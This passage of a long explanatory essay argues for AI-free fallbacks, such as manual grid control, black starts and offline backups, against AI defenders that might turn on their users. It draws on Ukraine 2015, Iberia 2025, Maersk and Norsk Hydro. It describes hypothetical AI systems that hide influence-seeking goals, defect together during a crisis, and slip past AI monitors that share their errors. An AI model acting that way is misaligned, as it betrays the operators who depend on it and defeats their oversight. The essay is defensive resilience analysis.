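# Defenses that work without AI, as a hedge against AI systems that turn on their users

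## AI defenders that may turn, and why a fallback must not rely on AI

An AI defender is an AI system that people use to protect themselves, their networks or their territory, including against other AI systems. An AI defector is an AI system that acts against the people who trusted or deployed it. The same system can be a defender for years and then become a defector. One hedge against this is to keep defenses that still work when every AI system has failed, been switched off by its operators, or turned hostile. Most of the evidence on how such defenses perform comes from failures that AI did not cause, such as power cuts and cyberattacks by people, so it applies more directly to losing an AI system than to being attacked by one.

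Suppose a water company in a large city puts an AI defender in charge of its security. The system monitors network traffic, disconnects computers that look infected, decides which staff accounts may send commands to the pumps, and filters false readings out of the sensor data. For three years it stops every attack, and the company lays off most of its night staff. Then a storm knocks out part of the region's power, and in the same week the defender locks the operators out and stops the pumps. The company could not have distinguished this system from a loyal one by reading the logs from those three years.

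### What a good record proves

Part of the difficulty is statistical. If a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show at that confidence that a system fails less than once in a million times, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods cannot establish how reliable life-critical software is. They were writing about ordinary programs, which have no motive to hide faults, as an AI system might.

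Trials also cannot distinguish a loyal AI system from a patient defector while people can still correct it. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), explained why in a 2023 talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. Misbehaving is a losing strategy under those conditions, so both systems do the same things. Correction may even make matters worse. If engineers penalize a system for wrecking a server, it may learn not to wreck servers, or it may learn to avoid only the bad behavior that someone would detect. Christiano did not know which of these the system would learn.

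He called these conclusions speculative and put the chance of such outcomes at "tens of percent", well short of very likely. He also expected that, if the problem is real, laboratory experiments would probably reveal it in advance. This qualification is fair, because an experiment that offers a system a tempting chance to defect is better evidence than years of routine work, provided the system cannot tell the experiment from a real opportunity.

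### Christiano's correlated automation failure

The argument for worrying about many systems at once is older. Christiano set it out in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, roughly as follows.

1. Training keeps whatever behavior scores well. A system that seeks influence for its own ends would also score well, because doing the job is a good way to gain influence. Christiano did not claim to know how often training would produce such systems.
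2. Such a system starts out useful and looks harmless, so people give it more to do.
3. From time to time an AI system fails badly in public. An automated company takes its investors' money and runs, for instance. People fix the fault. The better they are at fixing small failures, the less likely they are to see a medium-sized one, which might have frightened them into paying for serious precautions.
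4. Reliance grows until people could no longer recover from what Christiano called "a correlated automation failure". A correlated failure is the failure of many systems together from a shared cause. Past this point an influence-seeking system has less to gain from playing along.
5. The break probably comes during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because that is when recovery first becomes impossible. A few systems go wrong, the disturbance spreads, and other systems fail because the world no longer resembles the one they trained on.

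Most of the doubt is about step 1. Christiano himself suggested that developers, who modify successful systems gradually, may get roughly the right behavior before a system is sophisticated enough to scheme. But a reader who rejects step 1 can still accept much of step 4, since a bad update to every copy of a popular model could also stop many services at once, even if no system was scheming. In the 2023 talk, Christiano guessed that people would probably have coped if every deep-learning system of the day had turned on them at once, a judgment based on how little the world then relied on those systems.

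*What failure looks like* also contains the case for a hedge. Christiano found it hard to see how unaided people could withstand such a failure without a deliberate, large-scale effort to reduce their dependence on AI, and he thought the effort might be very expensive. If it succeeded, it would delay the point of no recovery, and it might also deter an AI that was waiting for that point before defecting.

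### Why a second AI may be a poor backup

Having AI defenders monitor one another works against single failures, and Christiano agreed that other systems would oppose a lone defector or report it. Monitoring becomes less reliable when the monitors share a weakness with the systems they monitor.

If three AI defenders each miss 1% of attacks and their failures are independent, an attack that must get past all three succeeds with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. But if a tenth of each defender's failures come from a cause that affects all three at once, that cause alone lets an attack through with probability 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. The remaining independent failures add less than one in a million (0.009 × 0.009 × 0.009), so attacks succeed about a thousand times as often as they would if all failures were independent.

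| Arrangement | Chance that everything fails |
| --- | --- |
| One AI defender | 1 in 100 |
| Three, fully independent | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three, with a tenth of failures shared | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Ten, with a tenth of failures shared | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Three, with a tenth shared, plus a crude fallback that fails 1 time in 10 for unrelated reasons | about 1 in 10,000 |

Adding seven more defenders of the same kind barely reduces the chance that every defense fails, while adding a mediocre fallback reduces it tenfold, as long as the shared cause does not affect the fallback. This is the main argument for a fallback that needs no AI. Reliability engineers call the fraction of failures that have a shared cause the beta factor. The value of one tenth used here is only an illustration, and it could be far too low for defection. Christiano compared the situation to a coup, in which each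 participant moves only when it expects the others to move too, so almost all failures of this kind would happen together.

Separately written programs can still fail together, as programmers found long before language models. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. In 1984 the researchers ran every version on a million random tests and compared the results with those of a 28th version they had good reason to trust. Six versions never failed, and the rest succeeded more than 99% of the time. Yet several versions failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict, and on some tests eight failed together. The students had given surprisingly similar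 answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest. Knight and Leveson also described a design that relies less on independence. The Airbus A310 ran two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. If they disagreed for long enough, the system disconnected itself, and backup procedures allowed the crew to land safely.

Language models have more in common than those students did. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On a leaderboard of 71 models, such pairs picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, where random choice would give a third. On another, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, where random choice would give 13%. Models from the same company tended to make the same mistakes, and so did more accurate models from different companies.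 When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it inflated the scores of weaker models because it marked wrong answers as right when it shared the error. An AI system that audits an AI defender could likewise miss the defender's mistakes if it shared them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models share more mistakes as they become more capable.

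*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three rival companies, on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. But part of that correlation would appear among people too, because any two sensible forecasters miss in the same direction when something surprising happens.

AI models that differ more tend to fail together less often. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured similarity among 38 models by how far a compression program could exploit patterns shared by two models' texts. On a scale where zero means no more joint failure than chance, the most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the most different 0.086. A company that has to back up one AI with another should therefore choose one as different as possible, but should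 not count on the two failing independently.

These experiments measured wrong answers, and none of them involved a system turning on its users. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, came closer to the question of loyalty, though by argument and without an experiment. They took seven alignment techniques and asked which of seven conditions could defeat each one. Three of the techniques fit cheaply into current practice: training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai judged all three vulnerable to the same five conditions:

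- very high capability, or sudden jumps in it
- deception that begins early in training
- narrow training on a bad task that produces bad behavior in general
- work that is about as hard to check as to do
- good conduct in training that does not carry over to new situations

Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals, was the only one of the seven techniques that avoided the problem of conduct that does not carry over. Dung and Mai expected it to be much less capable than its rivals for the foreseeable future. They called their analysis exploratory, and other analysts might well fill in the grid differently. But if it is even roughly right, defenders from competing companies that train by the same methods may turn under the same conditions, so buying from two suppliers protects less than it appears to.

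### Absent, silently wrong or hostile

A fallback is a way of keeping a function going, usually at a lower level, after people have lost the normal system or stopped trusting it. Retained capacity is the output on the fallback divided by normal output. Minimum service is the lowest level of the function that prevents grave harm. Suppose a city's water company normally delivers 200 million liters a day, and its staff can deliver 70 million by working the pumps and valves on site, so retained capacity is 0.35. That is enough if the city needs 50 million liters for drinking, hospitals and fire hoses, but if it needs 90 million, people will come to grave harm however well the staff have rehearsed.

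Whether those 70 million liters arrive depends on what has happened to the AI defender. It may be absent because the supplier has withdrawn it or its data center has lost power. It may be silently wrong, reporting that all is well while it misses an intruder or passes false readings. Or it may be hostile and use whatever access the company gave it against the operators.

Suppose the company's backup is a standby control room with ordinary screens and no AI, on the same network as everything else. If the defender is absent, the operators log in and carry on. An outage drill prepares them for little beyond this case. If the defender is hostile, the room may be useless, because the defender controls which accounts can log in and supplies the readings on the screens. The operators would then need a gauge they can read at the pump, a valve they can turn by hand, and a way to reach each other that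 does not run through the company's network. If the defender is silently wrong, nobody has a reason to switch to a backup, so the company needs an independent check, such as a chemist who tests the water every morning with her own kit.

Doing without AI is a much smaller sacrifice than doing without computers or automation. A float valve that closes when a tank is full is automation without a computer. A pump controller that runs a fixed program is a computer that automates the pump, but it is AI-free in operation, meaning that it needs no AI system while it runs (whether AI wrote the program or selected the data it acts on is a separate question). Such a controller is a perfectly good fallback if the AI defender is merely absent. If the defender is hostile, the company may have to go further, since a capable defector might reach any computer on the network. The company could put the controller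 behind an air gap, the physical separation of a computer or network from all outside networks, or use analog control, which relies on mechanical or electrical devices that run no software.

### Two early proposals

The 2024 blog post *Safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI* proposes that regulators require AI providers to build and test a replacement before any emergency, much as hospitals keep backup power. Its author cautions readers that the idea reflects only about 15 hours of work. In the post's example, OpenAI learns that copies of GPT-5, then still hypothetical, are colluding to launch a cyberattack while customers rely on the same model for cyberdefense. OpenAI warns those customers and immediately switches their requests to the older GPT-4, and the customers put human security experts on call. OpenAI restores GPT-5 after dealing with the threat.

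This plan is attractive when a model is absent or faulty, because the switch is fast and the customer loses little. The author wrote the post partly because GPT-4 had recently begun producing nonsense and OpenAI had taken seven hours to fix it. The author allows for fallbacks without AI, but first proposes switching to a weaker AI system that people trust more. The author left open whether such a system might share the fault that caused the emergency, whether the fallback needs an air gap, how to carry out the switch against a system that resists it, and how many seconds or hours of downtime each service can tolerate. After five years of AI that nobody can verify, the newest trusted model may be several generations old and too weak for the work. The plan is also mainly useful while the dangerous AI still runs on servers that people control.

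Tegan Maharaj, an AI safety researcher with a background in ecology, wanted backups that do not involve AI. In a short talk, *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety* (2025), she argued that people should expect AI disasters and prepare for them at every scale, from the individual to the country. The preparations she listed include physical and online AI-free safe zones, human back channels, drills and quarantine protocols. "We should always have a working human backup," she said. She also argued that people probably won't use an off switch unless they have something to fall back on, because shutting down AI costs so much money. This point applies to the 2024 post as well.

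Maharaj favored measures that carry little risk of their own. A human backup is one such measure, whereas research meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable. She did not have time to say what a safe zone would contain or how anyone would keep AI out of it. An AI-free hospital still orders drugs from suppliers and receives test results from laboratories, and they may use AI for everything. She also did not say what level of service the human backup must reach, or who would pay people to stay practiced at work that machines normally do. The water company would have to decide how many people must be able to run the pumps on site at three in the morning, and keep them on the payroll through years in which the AI defender makes them look unnecessary.

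## Running a power grid by hand

In December 2015, intruders took over the control systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. Staff had to drive out to the substations and work the equipment on site, as the water company would do with its pumps. The intruders were people, and they took over ordinary industrial software, but the case resembles a hostile AI defender in one important way, because the companies' own controls were being used against them.

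### Ukraine, December 2015

At about 3:30 p.m. on December 23, operators at one company watched their cursors move without their input and open circuit breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect parts of a grid. The attacks on the three companies began within 30 minutes of one another, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, that draws on interviews with the companies' staff. About 225,000 customers lost power. The attacks affected more than 50 substations, which lower the voltage of power before it reaches streets and buildings, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022).

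The intruders also tried to hinder repairs. They disabled the devices that control rooms used to operate distant breakers, erased computers, and tied up a call center for three hours so that customers could not report outages. Sobczak and Behr (2016), in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*, described how the intruders then cut the backup power to one control center, after which its staff could no longer see the state of their network.

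The operators took the control system offline and sent out crews. According to SANS, an organization that trains cybersecurity staff, the crews switched key substations from automatic to manual and closed the breakers by hand. SANS based its account on company statements and local media. One company, Kyivoblenergo, had lost 30 substations, which cut power to 80,000 customers, and it restored service to all of them by 6:56 p.m. Restoration took three to six hours across all three companies.

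Restoring normal operations took far longer. More than two months later, according to Idaho National Laboratory, the companies still could not operate the breakers remotely and were running the substations by hand. Every customer had power, so retained capacity was close to 1 when measured by electricity delivered. But the companies had lost most of their ability to detect and respond to new faults remotely, so if a breaker tripped at night, somebody might have to drive to it.

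Operating substations by hand takes many people. Covering one post around the clock requires about five employees, since a week has 168 hours and each employee works about 40 and sometimes takes leave. A company staffing 50 substations day and night would need about 250 people. The Ukrainian companies may have managed with fewer by moving crews around, but then each new fault would have lasted at least as long as the crew's drive to the substation.

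The harm was small by the standards of large blackouts. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), from SANS and the North American electricity industry's center for sharing threat information (E-ISAC), rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low because few of the country's customers lost power, and only briefly. Warm weather also limited the harm. Kyiv averages 28°F in December, but Sobczak and Behr reported highs in the 50s across much of the country that day. Hospitals and key government buildings had generators, and many of the people affected were used to power cuts.

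Other large services also kept working, so crews could buy fuel and use the roads. An AI that turned on its users after spreading through many industries might disrupt those services too. It might also attack every utility that had bought the same product, and keep attacking for weeks at a pace no team of people could sustain. The Ukrainian case is good evidence that crews can recover a small part of a grid from hostile controls while the rest of the country is functioning, but much weaker evidence that they could recover a whole country's grid.

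### What the crews had in their favor

The intruders had mostly opened breakers and wrecked computers and communication devices, but left the heavy electrical equipment in working order. If they had destroyed large transformers, closing the breakers would not have restored power, and the companies would have had to find spares.

The substations still had their Soviet-era manual controls, so workers could operate them by hand. E&E News quoted Suzanne Spaulding, an official at the US Department of Homeland Security, who credited "the folks who got in trucks and knew where to go". Running a grid this way requires both switches that people can operate and people who know where the switches are.

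The attack was also confined to distribution, the local part of a grid. The high-voltage transmission network above it was still live, so crews could restore power by closing the open breakers. Nobody had to start a power station or balance a whole country's supply and demand by telephone.

Automation made the Ukrainian companies vulnerable. SANS and E-ISAC observed that they were interesting targets because so many of their breakers could be opened remotely. This attack would not have worked on a grid without remote controls. But the companies had kept their manual controls when they added remote ones, and the outage might have lasted much longer if they hadn't.

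SANS doubted that utilities that depend more heavily on automation could restore large areas in the same way. Marty Edwards, who then directed the US government's response team for industrial control systems, told E&E News that manual control is easier to keep up in one small region than across several states. But Tom Fanning, the head of a large American utility, argued that the industry could run its grids by hand again, as it once had.

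Fanning was right about the past, but those older grids had staff living near the equipment. Michael Assante, Tim Roxey and Andy Bochman, three grid security specialists, made this point in a 2015 paper that E&E News described. One of them remembered a man called Fred, who slept at his substation with his dog and would change a setting when somebody told him to. The three proposed hiring people like Fred again for the most vital equipment, or installing backup controls that nobody can reprogram.

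FCW (2016), a magazine about government technology, reported concern that analog systems might be expensive to retrofit and might need operators with skills that had become less common as grids automated. Cris Thomas of the security company Tenable called the idea "a step backward" and preferred better patches and more secure code. More secure code reduces successful break-ins, but it helps less against an AI defender that turns on its users, because the AI already has legitimate access.

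CISA's advice in the Ukraine alert fits this case well. It recommended that companies plan for a breach by assuming that the control system is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". In a drill based on that assumption, staff cannot consult their usual screens. Assante also asked how a utility would know, after an attack, that nothing hostile was still hiding in its equipment. Operators in Ukraine ran the grid by hand for months partly because they did not know.

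### What is too fast for hands

A person can open or close a breaker but cannot keep a grid stable from one second to the next, because supply and demand have to match continuously.

Take a European grid, which runs at 50 hertz (Hz), meaning that its current completes 50 cycles a second. The generators that drive it spin in step with that frequency. If a power station drops out, the others supply the missing energy from their own rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. At first it falls at roughly this rate:

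fall in Hz per second = (50 × lost power) / (2 × H × running capacity)

H is the inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply their full output. Suppose 25 gigawatts (GW) of generators are running, H is 4 seconds, and 1 GW disappears. The frequency then falls by 50 × 1 / (2 × 4 × 25), or 0.25 Hz per second. If nothing responded, it would fall from 50 Hz to 49 Hz in four seconds, which is about the level at which European grids begin to disconnect customers automatically. Four seconds is too short for an operator to read an alarm, work out what has happened and call a power station.

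A governor can respond in time. The oldest form is a pair of weights that spin with the machine and swing outward as it speeds up. When the machine slows, the weights drop inward and a linkage opens the valve that admits steam or water. Engineers often set governors so that a 5% fall in frequency would raise output by the generator's full capacity. In the example, the missing 1 GW is 4% of capacity, so the governors would make it up once the frequency had fallen by 4% of 5%, which is 0.2%, or 0.1 Hz. The frequency would dip lower at first, then settle near 49.9 Hz, provided the generators had power in reserve. Operators could then take several minutes to bring it back to 50 Hz by telephoning power stations.

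Short circuits leave even less time. If a tree falls on a high-voltage line, the breaker should disconnect the line within about a tenth of a second, before the fault damages equipment or throws generators out of step. An electromechanical relay can trip the breaker without software. The fault current flows through a coil and pulls up an iron plunger, which closes a contact so that a battery can release the breaker's spring.

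| Task | Time available | What can do it without AI or software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disconnect a short circuit | about 0.1 seconds | electromechanical relay and breaker |
| Stop the frequency falling | a few seconds | mechanical governor |
| Return the frequency to normal | minutes | operators with telephones |
| Reconnect a substation | as long as the drive takes | a crew that knows the site |

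So a grid without AI can and must still use automatic controls. Many modern relays and governors run fixed programs, like the water company's pump controller, so the analog versions matter mainly when the AI system is hostile.

An analog relay responds to current and voltage, so it cannot distinguish a legitimate command from a malicious one. Ordinary relays would not have stopped the intruders in Ukraine, because opening a breaker on a healthy line is not an electrical fault.

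### How to restart a dead grid

When the network on the far side of the breaker is dead, operators need a black start, which means restarting the grid without power from another grid. A large power station cannot start on its own because its pumps, fans and controls need electricity before it can produce any.

1. **Start a plant that can start itself.** A hydroelectric plant is well suited to this. Water is already waiting behind the dam, and a battery or small diesel generator can supply the little power that the gates and the generator's magnets need.
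2. **Build an energized path.** Operators open the breakers around the plant so that it does not have to feed a whole city at once. Then they connect one line after another until the power reaches a larger station and can start its pumps. Long lines with little load on them push the voltage up, so each step needs checking.
3. **Add customers in blocks.** Each block slows the generators. With the governor setting above, a 10-megawatt block connected to 100 megawatts of generators lowers the frequency by 0.25 Hz after the first dip. The same block on a 10,000-megawatt grid would barely register. Blocks may also be bigger than expected, because after a long outage every refrigerator and heater in the district tries to run at the same moment.
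4. **Join the islands.** An island is a section of grid that runs on its own. Before closing the breaker between two islands, operators must match their voltage and frequency and wait until their cycles line up. A dial with a rotating needle is enough to show when. If they close the breaker at the wrong moment, the shock can damage generators or black out both islands again.

People can direct all four steps by telephone from a printed plan, while governors and relays do the fast work. They need working telephones, a plan that matches the equipment now installed, and practice.

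### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Operators had to run the grid by hand across continental Spain and Portugal after both power systems went completely dead at 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025. The collapse took less than 90 seconds and cut power to more than 50 million people, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

*28 April 2025 Blackout*, by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, summarizes what a 49-member expert panel concluded the following March. The panel blamed a combination of factors, including power oscillations and gaps in voltage control. Voltage rose quickly, generators disconnected, and the disconnections cascaded. ENTSO-E did not list hostile action among the causes.

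The first losses were small relative to Spain's installed generating capacity, which EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the power industry, puts at more than 125 GW. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that about 2.2 GW was lost in those 90 seconds, and cites a lack of automation as one reason the trouble escalated. In the minutes before, grid operators had already responded by reducing exports to France and connecting more lines in the south, which raised the voltage further.

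The collapse happened too fast for skilled operators who had working computers and took reasonable steps, which is a serious warning for anyone who hopes to run a grid by hand. Automatic equipment took the most useful action of that minute when it cut Iberia off from the rest of Europe, which carried on almost undisturbed. Such disconnections need only fixed rules about measured quantities, not AI. But the generators that dropped out in Spain also did so automatically. A device that protects one generator can endanger a grid when many such devices act together, so equipment without AI can suffer correlated failures too.

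The restoration drew on power from inside and outside the peninsula. The times below are in Spanish local time, and most come from ENTSO-E (2025) and PAC World, a trade publication on grid protection.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12:33 | Spain and Portugal go dead |
| 12:35 and 12:43 | Portugal asks two plants, Castelo do Bode (hydroelectric) and Tapada do Outeiro (gas), to black-start |
| 12:44 | A first high-voltage line from France is live again |
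| 13:04 | The link with Morocco is live again |
| by about 13:30 | Several Spanish hydroelectric plants have begun to black-start |
| 13:35 | The eastern link with France is live again |
| by 15:30 | Eight islands are running in Spain |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | The two Portuguese plants start, after failed attempts, and form two islands |
| 18:36 | A first line joins Spain and Portugal again |
| 21:35 | A second, larger line joins them in the south |
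| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is complete |
| about 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is complete |
| 07:00 | Spain has 99.95% of its demand back |

The information on hydroelectric starts in Spain comes from Modern Power Systems, the count of eight islands from Power Peak Digest, and the last figure from Red Eléctrica (2025), which operates Spain's transmission grid.

Spain therefore did not perform a pure black start, because it had French power eleven minutes after the collapse and Moroccan power twenty minutes after that. ENTSO-E's same-day statement, *Grid incident in the power systems of Spain and Portugal* (2025), attributes the first recoveries to both the hydroelectric plants and these links. ENTSO-E's published times do not show how long Spain would have needed alone.

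Portugal's recovery comes closer to answering that. Spain is its only neighbor by land, so Portugal had to rely on its own plants until 18:36. Its first successful start came more than three and a half hours after its first request. Six hours after the collapse, it had two islands running and still had to reconnect much of the country. The Ukrainian crews had restored every customer in the same length of time, but they only needed to reconnect local networks to a live grid, while the Portuguese had to build one.

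If utilities in several neighboring countries had bought the same AI defender and it turned against all of them at once, Spain might be in a position more like Portugal's, with no working grid across the border to draw power from. To prepare for this, a country should test its black-start plants on the assumption that no neighbor can help.

The plants that failed at first are a warning about untested fallbacks. heise online reported that units with black-start capability sometimes failed during the restoration, and Power Peak Digest reported that certain lines tripped repeatedly. A fictional fallback is one that exists in documents but lacks the staff, skills, parts or practice to work. The Portuguese plants did start in the end, so they were not fictional, but for several hours nobody could be sure of that. Digital Substation, a publication for grid engineers, concluded from the final report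 that black-start tests should be mandatory every three years and after significant changes to voltage regulators or protection systems.

The panel also called for better monitoring and closer exchange of data between operators. Both are sensible responses to an accidental blackout, but they add to the equipment and data that a hostile AI system might reach. A utility that adopts them therefore has more reason to keep a restart method that works without them.

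### An American attempt to build the backup in

Ukraine's recovery persuaded some American politicians to reconsider old controls. Senators Jim Risch of Idaho and Angus King of Maine sponsored the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, under which the Department of Energy's national laboratories would test how well "analog and nondigital" controls withstand remote attacks. According to PubKGroup's *Plan to Dumb-Down the Power Grid In Name of Cybersecurity Passed Senate*, the bill provided $10 million for a pilot program and $1.5 million for a working group. The Secretary of Energy would have 180 days to get the pilot running with the industry.

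Risch praised the American grid as "really, incredibly, dependable" when he opened a U.S. Senate hearing on the first version. That dependability is also an obstacle to this kind of spending, because a backup control that nobody has needed for twenty years looks like waste. A month after the Ukrainian attack, two grid regulators published a review of nine American utilities, which found that all nine had detailed plans for recovering from a widespread blackout. According to E&E News, the regulators then wrote 102 pages on how to improve those plans, such as by adding emergency startup capacity and battery backup.

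The Senate passed the bill, and Congress later enacted a version of it as part of the defense authorization law for fiscal year 2020. The sum was enough for trials but not for refitting even a modest share of the country's substations, and the Act did not require utilities to install anything.

The working group's task included a national strategy for cyber-informed engineering, which is a broader idea than bringing back old relays. Engineers who use it identify the worst thing that someone in full control of a plant's computers could make the plant do, then try to make that outcome physically impossible. A steam turbine, for example, may destroy itself if it spins too fast. Software can guard against this, but so can a spring-loaded bolt in the shaft. Above a certain speed, the bolt flies outward and strikes a lever that shuts off the steam. The bolt works without a computer, so an AI defector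 that controlled every computer in the building could not override it.

Such devices limit damage but do not keep the power on. When the bolt moves, the turbine stops, which might be enough for a hostile system's purposes. A utility that wants to preserve a minimum service needs physical limits that keep the equipment intact and a way for people to run it afterward. The Ukrainian companies recovered in hours because the intruders had left them with intact breakers and manual controls.

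### AI in grid operations

How much of this matters depends on what grid operators use AI for. As of 2026, the uses that they and their governments describe publicly are mostly advisory. The most established is forecasting. Machine-learning programs predict tomorrow's demand and the output of wind and solar farms, and people or conventional software then decide which power stations to run. It is hard to establish how many control rooms use AI for more than advice.

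Losing such a forecast would be a nuisance, but operators could fall back on simpler methods and keep more power stations in reserve. A forecast that is wrong without anyone noticing is more dangerous, because operators might run too few stations on an evening when the wind drops, though they would see the shortfall as it developed. Governors and relays would continue to work in either case. If an AI system that could send commands to breakers turned hostile, it could cut power directly by opening them, as hackers did in Ukraine.

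The trend is toward more use of AI in the grid. Bochman, who had argued for simplicity and for more Freds, now describes AI as "too efficient to overlook, too helpful to ignore" in an account of Idaho National Laboratory's work on AI in the grid. He also warns that AI may become unreliable when it receives bad data or when nobody checks its results, and that such unreliability is unacceptable in critical infrastructure. Utilities can follow both positions if they keep the simple controls while adding the new ones, as the Ukrainian companies had done.

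Restoring power after an outage may be the next grid task to involve AI. The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Office of Electricity Announces Prize Winners* lists a team from Orlando, Florida, that proposed an AI system to advise utilities in real time as they restore power after natural disasters. The system is only a proposal, and it could well speed up recovery after a hurricane. But if operators came to rely on it, AI would be part of the procedure they use when everything else has failed. They could guard against that by keeping the restart sequence on paper and occasionally practicing it with the AI switched off.

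## Working on paper after losing every computer: Maersk and Norsk Hydro

Most companies need information about their customers or orders to operate, unlike a utility crew, which can close a breaker without knowing anything about the customers behind it. A port, for example, can do little with a shipping container until somebody knows where it is going and who may collect it. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, lost access to such information in 2017, and Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminum producer, lost access to its orders in 2019. Both kept working, partly on paper, while their staff rebuilt the computers. In each case, people had attacked the company with malicious software that locked or wiped machines but did little to obstruct the recovery. The two cases are therefore better evidence of how a company would cope without its AI defender than of how it would cope with a hostile one.

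### Maersk, June 2017

NotPetya, a program that wiped computers as it spread from network to network, hit Maersk on June 27, 2017. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later told a panel covered by SecurityWeek that the company had to reinstall software on 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. He would normally have expected the job to take six months, but the staff did it in ten days.

Meanwhile, a ship carrying 10,000 to 20,000 containers reached a port every 15 minutes on average. iTnews' *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection* reports that Snabe said volume fell by only 20%. Staff handled the other 80% by hand, and he gave customers much of the credit. Customers could probably help because they had their own records of what they had shipped.

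That gives a retained capacity of 0.8, which probably overstates how much staff could do by hand. Maersk was taking online bookings again by Friday, three days after the attack, and its customer-facing operations returned to normal the following Monday, according to Smith (2017). Staff therefore had some of their systems back for much of the ten days. Snabe's figure is also a single average, so a terminal could have stood still for the first two days. Maersk had to resume container deliveries at its major ports, so the switch to manual work was not immediate everywhere. Nobody learned whether the company could have continued by hand for a month. The attack cost Maersk $250 million to $300 million, according to SecurityWeek.

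### The server in Ghana

Maersk had backups of almost all its servers, three to seven days old. But it had no backup of its domain controllers, according to Time Machine Go's *Sobering account of the NotPetya cyberattack* (2018), which quotes a WIRED investigation. A domain controller holds the directory of a company's network, including which users may open which systems. Without one, the staff could not put the restored servers back into service.

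Maersk had about 150 of these controllers, and each copied its data to the others, so staff could rebuild a broken one from any of the rest. Bekker (2018) explains that this arrangement did not account for losing all of them at once. Ten AI defenders that share a flaw could also all fail at once.

Administrators telephoned data centers around the world until they found one intact controller, in Ghana. A power cut had knocked it off the network before NotPetya arrived. The Ghana office's connection was so slow that sending the data to England would have taken days, and nobody in the office had a British visa. According to WIRED's account, quoted in Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018), one employee flew to Nigeria with the hard drive and handed it to a colleague at the airport, who carried it to London.

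The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the most devastating cyber attack in history* calls this luck, and some arithmetic supports that. If each of 150 controllers is offline for a fraction *p* of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is offline at a given moment is 1 − (1 − *p*)^150. That chance is 14% if *p* is 0.1%, or about nine hours a year, and 78% if *p* is 1%. So Maersk would have been more likely to lose its directory if its offices had had more reliable power.

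The rescue is good evidence that an offline copy works, though nobody at Maersk had decided to keep one. A hostile AI running the company's defenses might have noticed that one controller was missing and waited for it to reconnect before attacking. Keeping a copy deliberately would have been cheap, since the data fit on a drive that one traveler could carry. The company needed only somebody to make a new copy regularly, keep it disconnected and occasionally test that it worked.

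### Norsk Hydro, March 2019

Norsk Hydro's computers began locking up around midnight, Oslo time, on March 19, 2019. Two hours later, a worker in Hungary realized what was happening and followed a written procedure to take the whole network offline. By then, according to BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom*, 500 servers and 2,700 PCs were useless. Some 35,000 employees had lost access to the network. By early afternoon, *Aluminum Giant Norsk Hydro Targeted by ‘Extensive Cyber-Attack’* (Meyer, 2019) reported that the company had switched to manual operations "as far as possible".

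The switch took less than a day where it was possible, but some divisions managed it much better than others. The figures below come from Hydro (2019) and Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 28*.

| Division | Output on March 26 | Output on March 28 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy; bauxite and alumina | normal | normal |
| Primary metal (smelting); rolled products | normal, with more manual work | normal, with more manual work |
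| Extrusion in Europe and North America; precision tubing | 70–80% | 80–85% |
| Building systems | almost none | 40–50% |

A week after the attack, then, retained capacity was about 1 in smelting, 0.7 to 0.8 in most of the extrusion business and close to zero in building systems, which supplies parts for windows and facades. Claims Journal (2019) reported that most operations were at or near normal output by April 5, though billing was still late. The computers took longer to restore. Halvor Molland, the company's head of communication, said in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons* that most of the group had to get by for six to eight weeks as if it had thrown its computers out of the window.

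Extruded Solutions, the division that includes extrusion, tubing and building systems, bore about three-quarters of the cost in the first half of the year. Reinsurance News (2019) puts its share at 400 million to 500 million Norwegian kroner, out of 550 million to 650 million. The remaining 150 million or so includes costs outside the factories, but keeping output near normal in the other divisions also cost money, because the manual procedures took a lot of labor. Hydro later put the total at about 800 million kroner, or roughly $90 million. That was half a percent of the revenue in Hydro's *Financial statements and Board of Directors’ report 2019* (2020), but about a quarter of the year's underlying operating profit.

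### Why smelting kept going and extrusion did not

A smelter makes much the same metal every day. Workers feed each cell and draw off liquid aluminum based on the cell's condition, regardless of who ordered the metal, so most of the information they need is in front of them.

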